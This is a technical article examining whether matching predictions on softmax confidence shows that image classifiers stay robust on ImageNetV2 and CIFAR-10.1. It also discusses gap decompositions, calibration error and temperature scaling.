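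CINIC-10 also overlaps with the CIFAR-10 test set, which it is compared with. Its 90,000 test images include that entire set and 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Anzaku and colleagues define their method for test sets that share no images, yet they list all 90,000 as used. The overlap makes the raw gap smaller. If a classifier were right on 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images, all of the training images and 70% of the remaining images, which come from ImageNet, its accuracy on CINIC-10 would be 76%. The gap would be 19 points, compared with 25 if only the ImageNet images were counted. The procedure can also pair a CIFAR-10 test image with its own copy, because the copy gets the same label and confidence.

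The matching also runs in the opposite direction. Because CINIC-10 is the larger set, the procedure looks for a CINIC-10 match for each original CIFAR-10 image and discards at least 80,000 of the 90,000 CINIC-10 images. The remaining images resemble CIFAR-10 in confidence, and many of the least certain predictions drop out because CIFAR-10 has few like them. For both reasons, the 57% reduction is weak evidence of how classifiers perform on a faithful replica.

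### One network in detail

The 2025 paper gives separate accuracies for all four groups for one network, the BEiT model that lost 7.99 points on ImageNetV2.

| Group | Original test set | ImageNetV2 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 88.57% | 80.58% | 7.99 |
| Matched | 90.27% | 87.69% | 2.58 |
| Unmatched | 88.29% | 56.59% | 31.70 |

The 31.70-point difference in accuracy between the unmatched groups is not very meaningful. The unmatched original images are mostly surplus, and BEiT classifies them almost as accurately as it does the whole original test set. The unmatched ImageNetV2 images are those for which the procedure found no partner, and BEiT gets more than two in five of them wrong.

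The researchers don't say how many images that is, but the accuracies allow a rough estimate. Accuracy on all of ImageNetV2 is an average of the accuracies on its matched and unmatched images, weighted by their numbers. If $m$ is the matched share, then

$$80.58 = 87.69\,m + 56.59\,(1 - m), \quad \text{so} \quad m = \frac{80.58 - 56.59}{87.69 - 56.59} \approx 0.77.$$

About 7,700 of the 10,000 ImageNetV2 images therefore had a match, and 2,300 (23%) did not. BEiT made 1,942 errors on ImageNetV2, roughly 950 on the matched images and 990 on the unmatched ones, so the comparison leaves out about half of the errors it is meant to explain.

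The same calculation for the original test set gives about 7,100 matched images. The two matched groups must be equal in size, so the published figures are slightly inconsistent. The estimate from ImageNetV2 is more reliable because the two accuracies it uses are 31 points apart, so a small error in either hardly changes the result. On the original test set they are only 2 points apart, and an error of 0.03 points in the overall accuracy would explain the whole discrepancy.

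In the table, restricting the comparison to matched images raises BEiT's accuracy by 7.11 points on ImageNetV2 and by 1.70 points on the original test set, which reduces the gap by 5.41 points. The matched originals are slightly easier for BEiT than the average original, even though matching is meant to find originals on which BEiT is as uncertain as it is on the new images. For BEiT at least, the gap shrinks because matching removes difficult images from ImageNetV2, not because it selects equally difficult images from the original test set.

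An accuracy gap of 2.58 percentage points remains after matching on confidence. If the two groups of about 7,700 images each are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.6 to 3.6 points. The ten runs don't reduce this uncertainty much, since they change the pairs but use the same ImageNetV2 images each time. Inexact matching could explain some of the gap, because matched confidences can differ by up to 0.01, but it accounts for at most one point if accuracy changes one for one with confidence.

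ResNeXt-101, another large network, shows a similar pattern to BEiT. In the preprint, Anzaku and colleagues report a raw gap of 8.6 points and a matched gap of 3.1, using the narrower tolerance of 0.005. The network classified only 45.54% of the unmatched ImageNetV2 images correctly.

### Why uncertain predictions rarely find a partner

The original ImageNet test set has only 50 images per class, and accurate networks give most of them high confidence, so a new image with low confidence has few possible matches. Suppose a network predicts "strawberry" for 50 original images, 40 with confidence above 0.9 and 10 spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.9. If matched images can differ in confidence by at most 0.01, the match for a new image must come from a window 0.02 wide. Above 0.9, such a window contains about eight originals, which is plenty for the ten or so new images that the network also labels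 "strawberry". Below 0.9, it contains 0.29 originals on average, so a new image with a confidence of 0.55 has about a one in four chance of a match, even if no originals have already been matched to other new images.

In this example, widening the tolerance to 0.05 would raise the chance of a match to nearly four in five, and narrowing it to 0.005 would reduce it to about one in eight. The number of unmatched images could therefore change a lot with the tolerance, even though the researchers' conclusions did not.

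Matching on confidence alone largely avoids the shortage. If all 1,000 classes resembled the strawberry class, the original test set would have 10,000 predictions with confidence between 0.2 and 0.9, and every window would contain nearly 300 of them. Even if half of all ImageNetV2 images fell in this range, fewer than 150 per window would need a match. Almost every new image should therefore have one, including the uncertain images on which networks make many of their mistakes.

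The looser version is therefore the more informative test of whether lower confidence accounts for lower accuracy, even though it doesn't control for the predicted label. Anzaku and colleagues show its results only as curves in an appendix and don't give an average reduction. The paper and the 2025 talk also plot the fraction of ImageNetV2 images left unmatched for each network, but neither gives a typical value, so a reader who sees only the 64% reduction can't tell how many images it leaves out.

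### Which images stay unmatched

Anzaku and colleagues did look at what the unmatched images have in common. They measured the uncertainty of each prediction by its normalized entropy,

$$H_{\text{norm}} = -\frac{1}{\log K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i,$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $p_i$ the probability of class $i$. It is 0 when the network puts all the probability on one class and 1 when it gives every class the same probability. Unlike confidence, it depends on how the network distributes the rest of the probability. On ImageNet, a prediction with a confidence of 0.5 has a normalized entropy of 0.1 if a single rival class gets the other half, and 0.6 if the other 999 classes share it equally.

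Across all the networks, entropy was higher for the unmatched ImageNetV2 images than for the other three groups. ImageNetV2 images that received lower average confidence also tended to be unmatched for a larger share of the networks, with a correlation of −0.85 between the two measures. From these results, the researchers suggest that the accuracy drop may come from properties of ImageNetV2 that make networks more uncertain.

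The correlation is weak support for that suggestion, because the matching rule would produce a similar one even if the two test sets did not differ. If we drew 10,000 images at random from the original test set and looked for matches among the other 40,000, low-confidence images would again be scarce within each class. They would therefore go unmatched most often, and networks would make many mistakes on them. The paper does not report this check, which would show how many unmatched images to expect without any shift. Only an excess over that number would point to something peculiar about ImageNetV2.

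Average confidence is lower on ImageNetV2, which is better evidence that the sets differ because it doesn't depend on matching. This observation doesn't explain why confidence is lower. The researchers suggest studying the images that stay unmatched for every network to find out what sets them apart. They expect the unmatched group to vary between networks, since a picture may have a match when one network labels it "cat" with a confidence of 0.9 but not when another labels it "cat" with 0.7.

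### The researchers' conclusions

In a 2025 poster, Anzaku and colleagues set two conditions for concluding that a classifier behaves similarly on both test sets. The matched gap must be substantially smaller than the raw gap, and the relation between accuracy and confidence must be similar in all the groups. They give no threshold for either condition.

They check the second condition by plotting calibration curves for the groups, with bands showing the uncertainty in each confidence range. For BEiT, they judge the curves consistent, even though the groups' accuracies range from 57% to 90%. They show similar plots for a few other networks, including ResNeXt-101 and a small ResNet-18 in the preprint and EVA on the poster. The evidence for the second condition therefore covers only a few networks, while the evidence for the first covers all 564 classifiers.

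The researchers stated their conclusion more strongly over time. In 2022 they wrote that the loss of accuracy "may not be as large" as earlier work had reported. In 2025 they wrote that performance "remains robust, contrary to earlier findings" and that the drop probably comes from harmless differences between the datasets. They also think their results support the view that biased selection of the new images caused much of the drop. On the poster, they warn that treating the raw gap as a failure of the classifiers could lead to efforts to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

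Both versions cover the same number of classifiers and the same pairs of test sets. The later one adds the average reductions, the accuracy of the unmatched originals, the check on tolerances and the entropy analysis. None of these additions directly tests whether the classifiers are robust, so the earlier wording fits the evidence better. The matched gap is smaller than the raw gap, but its size alone doesn't settle what it implies about a classifier's ability. BEiT is still wrong on 19% of ImageNetV2 images, compared with only 11% of the originals.

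The researchers are more cautious about softmax confidence itself, acknowledging that modern networks are often overconfident and that some common designs can give arbitrarily high confidence to inputs very unlike their training data. They use softmax confidence as a baseline and expect that a better measure of uncertainty could make the comparison more accurate. They also argue in the preprint that the method doesn't need well-calibrated probabilities. A network that is overconfident in the same way everywhere can still be useful, since its users can correct the probabilities afterwards.

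That argument supports the general idea of comparing like with like, but the fixed tolerance makes the result depend on the scale of a network's confidence. With two classes, a prediction whose winning score leads by 3 has a confidence of 0.953, and one with a lead of 4 has a confidence of 0.982, which is too far apart to match. Doubling all the scores changes no predicted label, but the confidences become 0.998 and 0.9997, which are close enough to match. An overconfident network can therefore have more matched images than a better calibrated network that makes exactly the same mistakes, and the two can have different matched gaps.

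## What does a small gap between matched predictions show?

Anzaku and colleagues take a small matched gap, along with consistent calibration curves, as a sign that the accuracy drop comes from the new dataset rather than from flaws in the model. But a classifier that generalizes badly can also have a matched gap of zero. The gap depends on whether confidence falls along with accuracy, and both can fall a great deal together.

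### Splitting the raw gap

Suppose we sort a classifier's predictions into bins by confidence. For each bin $b$, let $p_{\text{old}}(b)$ and $p_{\text{new}}(b)$ be the shares of the old and new test images that fall in it, and $\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(b)$ and $\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(b)$ the accuracy on those images. Overall accuracy is the average over the bins, weighted by the shares, so

$$\text{raw gap} = \sum_b p_{\text{old}}(b)\,\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(b) - \sum_b p_{\text{new}}(b)\,\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(b).$$

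Now add and subtract $\sum_b p_{\text{new}}(b)\,\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(b)$. This is the accuracy the classifier would have with the new set's mix of confidence if it were still as accurate at each level as on the old set. Rearranging gives

$$\text{raw gap} = \underbrace{\sum_b \left[p_{\text{old}}(b) - p_{\text{new}}(b)\right]\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(b)}_{\text{mix term}} + \underbrace{\sum_b p_{\text{new}}(b)\left[\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(b) - \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(b)\right]}_{\text{within-bin term}}.$$

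The mix term is the accuracy lost because more predictions fall in the less accurate bins. The within-bin term is the accuracy still lost when confidence is equal. A hypothetical classifier with two bins shows the arithmetic.

| Confidence | Share of old set | Accuracy on old set | Share of new set | Accuracy on new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 90% | 60% | 88% |
| Low | 20% | 40% | 40% | 35% |

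Overall accuracy is 80% on the old set (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40) and 66.8% on the new one (0.6 × 88 + 0.4 × 35). The raw gap of 13.2 points is the sum of the mix term, 10.0 points (0.2 × 90 − 0.2 × 40), and the within-bin term, 3.2 points (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5).

If every new image can be matched to an old one, the matched old images have the same mix of confidence as the new set. Accuracy is then 70% on the matched old images and 66.8% on the new ones, so the matched gap is the within-bin term, 3.2 points. That is 76% smaller than the raw gap, a larger reduction than the average on ImageNetV2. Matching removes 10 points from the gap without changing the classifier's errors, and it still mislabels 332 of every 1,000 new images, compared with 200 of every 1,000 old ones.

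The exact size of the two terms depends on which shares we use to weight the accuracy differences. We could equally have used the old shares, which gives 10.6 and 2.6 points instead of 10.0 and 3.2. One remedy is the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a joint result among players by averaging each player's contribution over every order in which they could have joined. Here it would give 10.3 and 2.9 points. *Why Did the Model Fail?* treats the attribution of performance changes as a cooperative game in which the players are the different shifts in the data.

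The figures change again when some images can't be matched. With 1,000 images in each set, the example has 600 high-confidence pairs but 200 low-confidence pairs, because the old set has only 200 low-confidence images. The classifier correctly labels 77.5% of the old images in these pairs and 74.75% of the new ones, a gap of 2.75 points. The 200 unmatched new images all have low confidence, and the classifier gets 65% of them wrong.

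Matching doesn't have to shrink the gap. Suppose a classifier became more confident on the new images while getting worse at them, moving from 60% high-confidence predictions to 80%, with accuracy falling from 90% to 75% at high confidence and from 40% to 25% at low confidence. The raw gap would be 5 points and the within-bin term 15. The smaller gaps that Anzaku and colleagues found are therefore a real result about these networks, though the direction was fairly predictable. The networks were less confident on ImageNetV2 on average, and they are generally more accurate when more confident, so the mix term was very likely to be positive, and matching adds a measurement of its size.

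### Perfect calibration and constant confidence

If a classifier is perfectly calibrated on both test sets, its accuracy at each level of confidence is the same on both, so the matched gap (the within-bin term) is zero. The raw gap then equals the fall in average confidence, which can be any size.

A hypothetical classifier has a confidence of either 0.99 or 0.5 in every prediction, and on both test sets its accuracy at each level equals its confidence. On the old set, 90% of its predictions have a confidence of 0.99, but on the new set only 10% do. Its accuracy falls from 94.1% to 54.9%, a loss of 39.2 points that would make it useless for most purposes. Yet its matched gap is zero, a 100% reduction, and its calibration curves on the two sets are identical. It therefore meets both of Anzaku and colleagues' conditions for concluding that a classifier behaves similarly on two test sets.

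In their 2022 preprint, Anzaku and colleagues note that a model can be well calibrated and have low accuracy, or the reverse, and they list this as a weakness of expected calibration error. They present their own method as an improvement because it considers accuracy and confidence together. But it measures accuracy at a given confidence, which good calibration determines.

At the other extreme, a classifier attaches the same confidence to every prediction. All of its images fall in one bin, so the mix term is zero. Matching on confidence alone pairs its images at random, so the matched gap equals the raw gap, apart from chance. If this classifier lost one point of accuracy, its reduction would be 0%, and it would rank far below the classifier that lost 39 points when ordered by percentage reduction.

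Because the tolerance is fixed, rescaling a network's scores can bring any network close to this second extreme. Dividing all the scores by a large enough number gives each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes a probability near 0.001, so every prediction lies within 0.01 of every other. Matching on labels as well would still adjust for the mix of predicted classes, but not for confidence. The matched gap therefore depends on a network's confidence scores as much as on its ability to recognize things.

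### Confidence as a result of the shift

Matching predictions on confidence differs from matching patients in medical statistics, where researchers choose characteristics that the treatment cannot have changed, such as age or the severity of the illness beforehand. Suppose a drug causes heart attacks by raising blood pressure, and someone matches treated and untreated patients on their blood pressure after treatment. This would pair treated patients with untreated ones whose pressure was high anyway, so the two groups would have similar numbers of heart attacks. The drug would look harmless because the matching had removed the difference in blood pressure through which it causes heart attacks.

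The classifier computes its confidence from the new image, using the same scores that determine the predicted label. Whatever causes more errors on the new images can therefore also lower confidence. Comparing predictions with equal confidence then hides the part of the accuracy drop that comes with lower confidence.

For example, suppose a classifier is 95% confident on most of the old photographs of buses but only 55% confident on most of the new ones, and gets many more of the new ones wrong. The new buses might be half hidden behind trucks, so that people would hesitate over them too. Or they might be in plain view and easy for anyone to recognize, but have a color scheme that was rare in the training images, in which case the classifier has failed to generalize. The confidences and errors, and therefore the matched gap, could be the same in both cases.

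In the difficulty model of Recht and colleagues, a classifier with skill $s$ labels an image of difficulty $\tau$ correctly with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$. Suppose the classifier's confidence equals this probability. Two images with the same confidence then have the same chance of a correct label, so the matched gap is zero whether the new images are harder or the classifier has less skill on them. Matching on confidence therefore separates these two explanations no better than the raw gap does.

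Matched images may also differ in ways that confidence doesn't capture. An image from the old test set with a confidence of 0.55 may be too blurred for anyone to label with certainty, while its match from the new test set may be a sharp picture of a bus in an unusual color. Anzaku and colleagues describe such images as similar "as judged by the outputs of a model", and that model is the one being tested.

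The classifiers' lower confidence on ImageNetV2 may well reflect harder images, so they did not necessarily generalize badly. But evidence that the images are harder has to come from something other than the classifiers' output, such as people's judgments of the same images.

### The case for matching

Anzaku and colleagues have a practical reason for using confidence, which every classifier supplies without extra measurement. They recommend the method for cases like ImageNetV2, where overfitting cannot fully explain a drop and it is hard to say how the two datasets differ. A medical researcher can list the patient characteristics that might matter, but no one has a comparable list for photographs, and measuring even a few properties of 60,000 images would take a lot of work.

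The method can detect when a classifier makes more errors on the new images without becoming less confident, so that its users get no warning. A large matched gap shows this failure, and a small one is evidence against it, at least for the images that have partners. A small gap is also good evidence for what Anzaku and colleagues assumed, that confidence tracks accuracy in much the same way on both test sets. To conclude from this that performance "remains robust", one must also assume that the model is not at fault for the fall in confidence.

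In the preprint, Anzaku and colleagues also call consistent behavior in different environments "a desirable property", since users could infer how well a deployed model is doing from its reported uncertainty. They are right, and this consistency can make a classifier with the larger raw gap preferable for some uses. The classifier in the two-bin table lost 13.2 points but is still right on 88% of its high-confidence predictions. A second classifier could start out identical, keep 80% of its predictions at high confidence on the new set, and become 5 points less accurate in each bin. Its raw gap would be only 5 points, but it would be wrong on 15% of its high-confidence predictions, compared with 12% for the first classifier. Someone who acts only on confident predictions, and for whom mistakes have serious consequences, might choose the first.

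Someone who chose the first classifier for its consistency would get fewer predictions that are both confident and correct. Of every 1,000 new images, the first classifier is both confident and correct on 528, and the second on 680. Consistency and accuracy both matter, and a gain in one doesn't cancel a loss in the other.

The stronger claim would have direct support if the matched gap stayed large for a classifier that everyone agrees has failed to generalize. Anzaku and colleagues leave tests on shifts with a known cause to future work. Their closest test uses CINIC-10, most of whose images come from a different source than CIFAR-10's. Matching reduced the gap there by 57%, nearly as much as the 61% on CIFAR-10.1, a careful replica of CIFAR-10. If the percentage reduction separated harmless differences from serious ones, we would expect these two reductions to be further apart. The comparison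 is only suggestive, given the problems with the CINIC-10 figure.

### Holding something else fixed

Machine learning researchers often split a performance gap in two, usually by holding fixed the model's inputs rather than its output. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Singh, Xia and colleagues describe the standard version. One part of the gap comes from a change in the features $X$ that the model receives, and the other from a change in how the outcome $Y$ depends on those features. The split into a mix term and a within-bin term has the same form, with confidence in place of $X$.

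Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a three-part version that also deals with cases lacking a counterpart in the other dataset. They compare the two datasets on a third, hypothetical population made up of cases that are common in both. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the densities of the old and new data, meaning how common each kind of case $x$ is, the density of this shared population is

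$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}.$$

It is close to zero wherever either dataset has almost no cases. Writing $a_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $a_{\text{new}}(x)$ for the model's accuracy on cases of kind $x$ in each dataset, and $\mathbb{E}_S$ for an average over the shared population, the raw gap becomes

$$\left(A_{\text{old}} - \mathbb{E}_S[a_{\text{old}}]\right) + \left(\mathbb{E}_S[a_{\text{old}}] - \mathbb{E}_S[a_{\text{new}}]\right) + \left(\mathbb{E}_S[a_{\text{new}}] - A_{\text{new}}\right),$$

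where $A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$ are the overall accuracies. Cai and colleagues interpret the first bracket as the loss from a larger share of cases that are hard but familiar, the second as the loss from a changed relation between features and outcome, and the third as the loss on cases that were rare or absent in the old data.

Nobody can draw samples from the hypothetical population, so the researchers imitate it by weighting the data they have:

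1. Train a second model, the domain classifier, to tell which dataset a case comes from. Its output $\pi(x)$ is the probability that case $x$ comes from the new one.
2. If the datasets are equally large, give each old case the weight $\pi(x)$ and each new case the weight $1 - \pi(x)$. Unequal sizes require a correction to both weights.
3. Compute the weighted accuracy on each dataset. These two figures estimate $\mathbb{E}_S[a_{\text{old}}]$ and $\mathbb{E}_S[a_{\text{new}}]$.
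4. Subtract neighboring figures to get the three terms.

If the domain classifier assigns a 50% probability that an old case came from the new dataset, that case gets a weight of 0.5. If the probability is only 2%, the case gets a weight of 0.02 and counts 1/25 as much.

Matching is a cruder way to build a shared population. Cai and colleagues also tried defining that population by the smaller of the two densities at each point, and the resulting terms were similar. One-to-one matching between equally large sets produces this kind of population, because the number of pairs of any kind of image is limited by whichever set has fewer of that kind. Cai and colleagues also let the user hold fixed a few chosen features, the label, information about how the data were collected, or features the model has learned, instead of the full input. Confidence matching is close to a special case in which the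 user holds fixed the predicted label and the confidence.

We can therefore use BEiT's published accuracies to split its 7.99-point loss on ImageNetV2 into three terms. The first is −1.70 points, because BEiT is slightly more accurate on the matched originals than on all of them. The second is the matched gap of 2.58 points. The third, by far the largest, is the 7.11 points lost on combinations of label and confidence that are more common in the new set than in the old. Cai and colleagues take a large third term as a reason to collect more training data of the missing kind. Anzaku and colleagues leave this loss out of the matched gap and treat the small gap that remains as a sign of robustness.

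### Tests on census data and satellite images

Cai and colleagues first tested their method on predicting from census records whether a person has a job. They created the shifts in the data themselves, so they knew what the answer should be. They then applied the method to satellite photographs, where the cause of the accuracy drop was unknown. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

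| Model and shift | Harder but familiar cases | Changed relation | Rare or unseen cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs: trained in West Virginia without data on education, tested in Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 | 8.42 |
| Jobs: trained only on people up to 25, tested on everyone | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 | 17.43 |
| Jobs: trained with too many people up to 25, tested on everyone | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 | 7.45 |
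| Satellite images: standard training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 | 7.40 |
| Satellite images: DANN | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 | 7.03 |

In the census tests, most of the accuracy loss comes from the expected source. People in Maryland tend to have more education than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment, so if a model lacks education data, the relation between its other features and employment differs between the two states. Adding education and retraining the model on West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. For the model trained only on young people, nearly all the loss is on unfamiliar cases, and training on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but too few of them, giving them more weight raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

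The satellite task was to classify land use. The training images date from before 2013 and the new ones from 2016 or later, with a different mix of world regions. Cai and colleagues compared ordinary networks with ones trained by DANN (domain-adversarial neural network), a method that also uses unlabeled images from the new period. DANN trains a network to represent old and new images in ways that are hard to tell apart, in the hope that what it learns from the old images will also work on the new ones. For this task, they held fixed the output of each network's second-to-last layer, the internal features from which the last layer computes the class scores, and averaged the results over three training runs.

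The ordinary networks and DANN lost almost the same amount of accuracy, and DANN was no better on the new images. The ordinary networks were just as accurate on old and new images with similar features. They lost accuracy because more of the new images had features on which they do badly. DANN made the features of old and new images overlap, as intended, but most of its loss then occurred among images with similar features.

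This is the closest thing to an experimental test of the inference from a small matched gap. Holding the network's own features fixed removes the whole gap for the ordinary networks but only a quarter of it for DANN. Both lost about 7 points, yet judging robustness by the remaining gap would lead to the conclusion that the ordinary networks had generalized perfectly and DANN had failed. Confidence is a much coarser summary than the features it comes from, so matching on confidence might have given different figures. The same reasoning still applies, because the loss is real whether or not matching accounts for it.

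### How much to hold fixed

Cai and colleagues did not apply their method to ImageNetV2 or CIFAR-10.1, and doing so would raise the problem of what to hold fixed. At one extreme, we hold the complete image fixed. A trained classifier gives the same image the same label every time, so accuracy on it can't depend on which dataset it belongs to unless the people who label the two datasets would disagree about it. Without such disagreement, the middle term must be zero, however much accuracy the classifier loses. At the other extreme, we hold nothing fixed, and the middle term is the entire raw gap. Holding confidence fixed falls between these extremes, so a partial reduction is roughly what we should expect.

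The result also depends on how good the domain classifier is. The networks that Recht and colleagues trained to tell CIFAR-10 test images from CIFAR-10.1 images did little better than guessing. A domain classifier that weak would give every image a probability near one half, so all images would get nearly the same weight. The weighted accuracies would then barely differ from the ordinary ones, and almost all of the loss on CIFAR-10.1 would be assigned to the middle term. Confidence matching removes 61% of that loss on average. These results conflict only if we read the middle term as the share of the loss caused by the model.

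In the supplement to the published version of their paper, Cai and colleagues call the choice of features critical and warn against using any that identify the dataset outright. If all the old photographs had one file format and all the new ones another, holding the format fixed would leave nothing to compare. If the two sets overlap only slightly, the weighted averages rest on few cases and become unreliable.

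Averages over all matched images can also hide large losses in particular groups. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, first look for any subgroup whose loss is unacceptably large, and then for the specific variables that explain it. The obvious subgroups in ImageNetV2 are its 1,000 classes, but each class has only ten new images, so a single image changes its accuracy by ten percentage points.

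### Separating harder cases from a worse model

Even a well-chosen set of features doesn't distinguish a harder test from a weaker model. That requires knowing how well anyone could do on the same cases. The supplement by Cai and colleagues describes a way to split up the model's regret instead of its loss (a measure of its errors). Regret is the model's loss minus the loss of the best available model for that population. It stays the same if the new cases are simply harder, because the best model does worse on them too, but it grows if the model has failed to adapt.

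A comparison in the employment data between people aged 25 or under and people aged 18 or over illustrates this. The shared group is roughly people aged 18 to 25. A model trained on everyone is least accurate in this group, because hardly anyone under 18 has a job, whereas people between 18 and 25 may be either working or studying. Accuracy therefore falls from the younger population to the shared group, then rises from the shared group to all adults. Regret grows in both steps. Its growth in the first step means that harder cases don't explain all of the fall in accuracy. In the second step, regret grows even though accuracy rises, because the cases get easier faster than the model gets better at them.

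For ImageNetV2, the same calculation would require the best possible classifier for the new kind of image, and ten images per class are far too few to train one. Recht and colleagues tried something similar in their retraining experiment on CIFAR-10, but they had too few new images to find out how good a classifier could become.

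## Does a given level of confidence mean the same on the new images?

The matched gap can be small only if a classifier's calibration curve is nearly the same on both test sets. Anzaku and colleagues plotted these curves for only a few networks, but calibration researchers have measured many more on ImageNetV2, using all 10,000 images, including those the matching procedure cannot pair. Their results suggest that the curve often shifts by only a few percentage points, less than accuracy falls, but for some versions of a network it shifts almost as much as accuracy.

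### Expected calibration error

Most of these studies report the expected calibration error (ECE), the average distance between the calibration curve and the diagonal. If we sort $n$ predictions into bins by confidence, and bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of them with accuracy $\text{acc}(b)$ and average confidence $\text{conf}(b)$, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

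Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions, grouped into two bins by confidence. The first bin has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 90%, and 51 of them (85%) are correct. The second has 40 with an average confidence of 60%, and 26 of them (65%) are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 points. Over all 100 predictions, however, average confidence is 78% and accuracy is 77%, because overconfidence in the first bin is partly offset by underconfidence in the second. The absolute values in the ECE formula prevent this cancellation, but as a result the ECE doesn't show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident.

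We need to know the direction to draw conclusions about the matched gap. The three invented networks below are each 3 points less accurate on the new images at every level of confidence, so each has a matched gap of 3 points.

| Network | Accuracy minus confidence, original set | Accuracy minus confidence, new set | ECE, original set | ECE, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | −5 | −8 | 5 | 8 |
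| Underconfident | +5 | +2 | 5 | 2 |
| Close to the diagonal | +1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The ECE rises for the first network, falls for the second and stays the same for the third. The change in ECE is therefore a fair estimate of the matched gap only if the network is overconfident on both sets or underconfident on both. Even then the estimate is approximate, because the mix of confidence levels also changes.

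*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) discusses two further problems caused by the choice of bins. Wide bins can hide calibration errors. If a bin holds 100 predictions at 60% confidence and 100 at 80%, and 70% of each group are correct, the bin adds nothing to the ECE although both groups are off by 10 points. Narrow bins hold few images, so chance fluctuations in accuracy count as calibration error. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins of equal size, so each bin held 100 images on ImageNetV2 and 400 on the part of the original test set they used. In a bin where a perfectly calibrated network is right 80% of the time, chance alone would produce an average error of about 3.2 points with 100 images and 1.6 with 400. Some of a measured rise in ECE on ImageNetV2 may therefore come from the smaller test set, especially for a network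 that is nearly perfectly calibrated.

Anzaku and colleagues noted that a low ECE doesn't imply high accuracy. A program that guesses CIFAR-10 labels at random, always with 10% confidence, has an ECE of zero.

### Temperature scaling

The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's scores by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

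A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. With the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers confidence from 0.665 to 0.506. Researchers choose the $T$ that minimizes the average negative logarithm of the correct label's probability on labeled images that the network hasn't trained on. Guo and colleagues found this adjustment surprisingly effective on most of their datasets. The adjustment doesn't change any predicted labels, so the raw gap stays the same.

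Temperature scaling also helps to explain why overconfidence on both test sets need not widen the accuracy gap between them at matched confidence. With two classes and $T = 2$, every prediction with a confidence of 0.95 moves to 0.81, whichever set it comes from. If 80% of these predictions are correct on both sets, the network is overconfident by 15 points before scaling and almost calibrated afterwards, but the accuracy gap is zero throughout. If 80% are correct on the original set and only 74% on the new one, no temperature can remove the 6-point gap. With more than two classes, predictions that share a confidence before scaling can differ afterwards, because the rescaled confidence also depends on the individual scores of the other classes.

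Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, point out that ordinary temperature scaling assumes a correction fitted on the original data also works on the new data. We can test this by fitting a temperature on the original images. If the network is then calibrated on those images but overconfident on the new ones, its accuracy at a given confidence is lower on the new images, and its ECE there is roughly the matched gap.

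### Networks trained on ImageNet

Minderer and colleagues measured 180 networks from 16 families on ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and many other test sets. Guo and colleagues had found in 2017 that more accurate networks were often worse calibrated, but by 2021 some of the most accurate families were also among the best calibrated, including vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. The networks with the best combinations of accuracy and calibration on the original test set also had the best combinations on ImageNetV2 and the other natural shifts. More training data didn't explain the differences between families. For one ResNet design, the ECE after temperature scaling was 1.85 points whether the first stage of training used 1.3 million images or 300 million.

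The trend towards better calibration did not last. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (a ResNet, a vision transformer and a Swin transformer). On the original test set, ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 9.4 points, while the older vision transformer had 81.8% accuracy and an ECE of 3.8 points. The newer networks were underconfident, and the researchers did not isolate the cause.

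On ImageNetV2, the ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer networks and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones. The calibration curves show that accuracy fell relative to confidence in both groups. The newer networks started above the diagonal, where accuracy exceeds confidence, so this drop brought them closer to it. Their lower ECE therefore doesn't mean that the new images made them more reliable.

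We therefore estimate that the curves moved down by roughly 2 to 4 points for the newer networks and 2 to 5 for the older ones. The shift may be larger for any newer network that crossed the diagonal and became slightly overconfident, as in the third row of the invented example. Anzaku and colleagues found a matched gap of 2.58 points for a BEiT network, which is within the range for newer networks even though their comparison leaves out nearly a quarter of ImageNetV2. This is some evidence that leaving out those images doesn't hide a much larger shift, though it comes from only three newer networks.

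Temperature scaling fitted on original ImageNet images cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4 to 1.6 points on the original test set and also improved its calibration on ImageNetV2. For EVA, it made calibration on ImageNetV2 worse than no correction. This is probably because EVA's underconfidence had offset much of its shift toward overconfidence on the new images, and temperature scaling removed that offset.

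### Vision-language models

Zero-shot CLIP models classify ImageNet pictures by comparing each picture with the written class names, without training on ImageNet labels. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compares 84 of these models with 127 ordinary ImageNet networks on ImageNetV2 and several test sets that differ more from ImageNet. The CLIP models trained on 80 million captioned pictures from the LAION collection were much worse calibrated than the ordinary networks. CLIP's reputation for good calibration rested mainly on models trained on a different collection.

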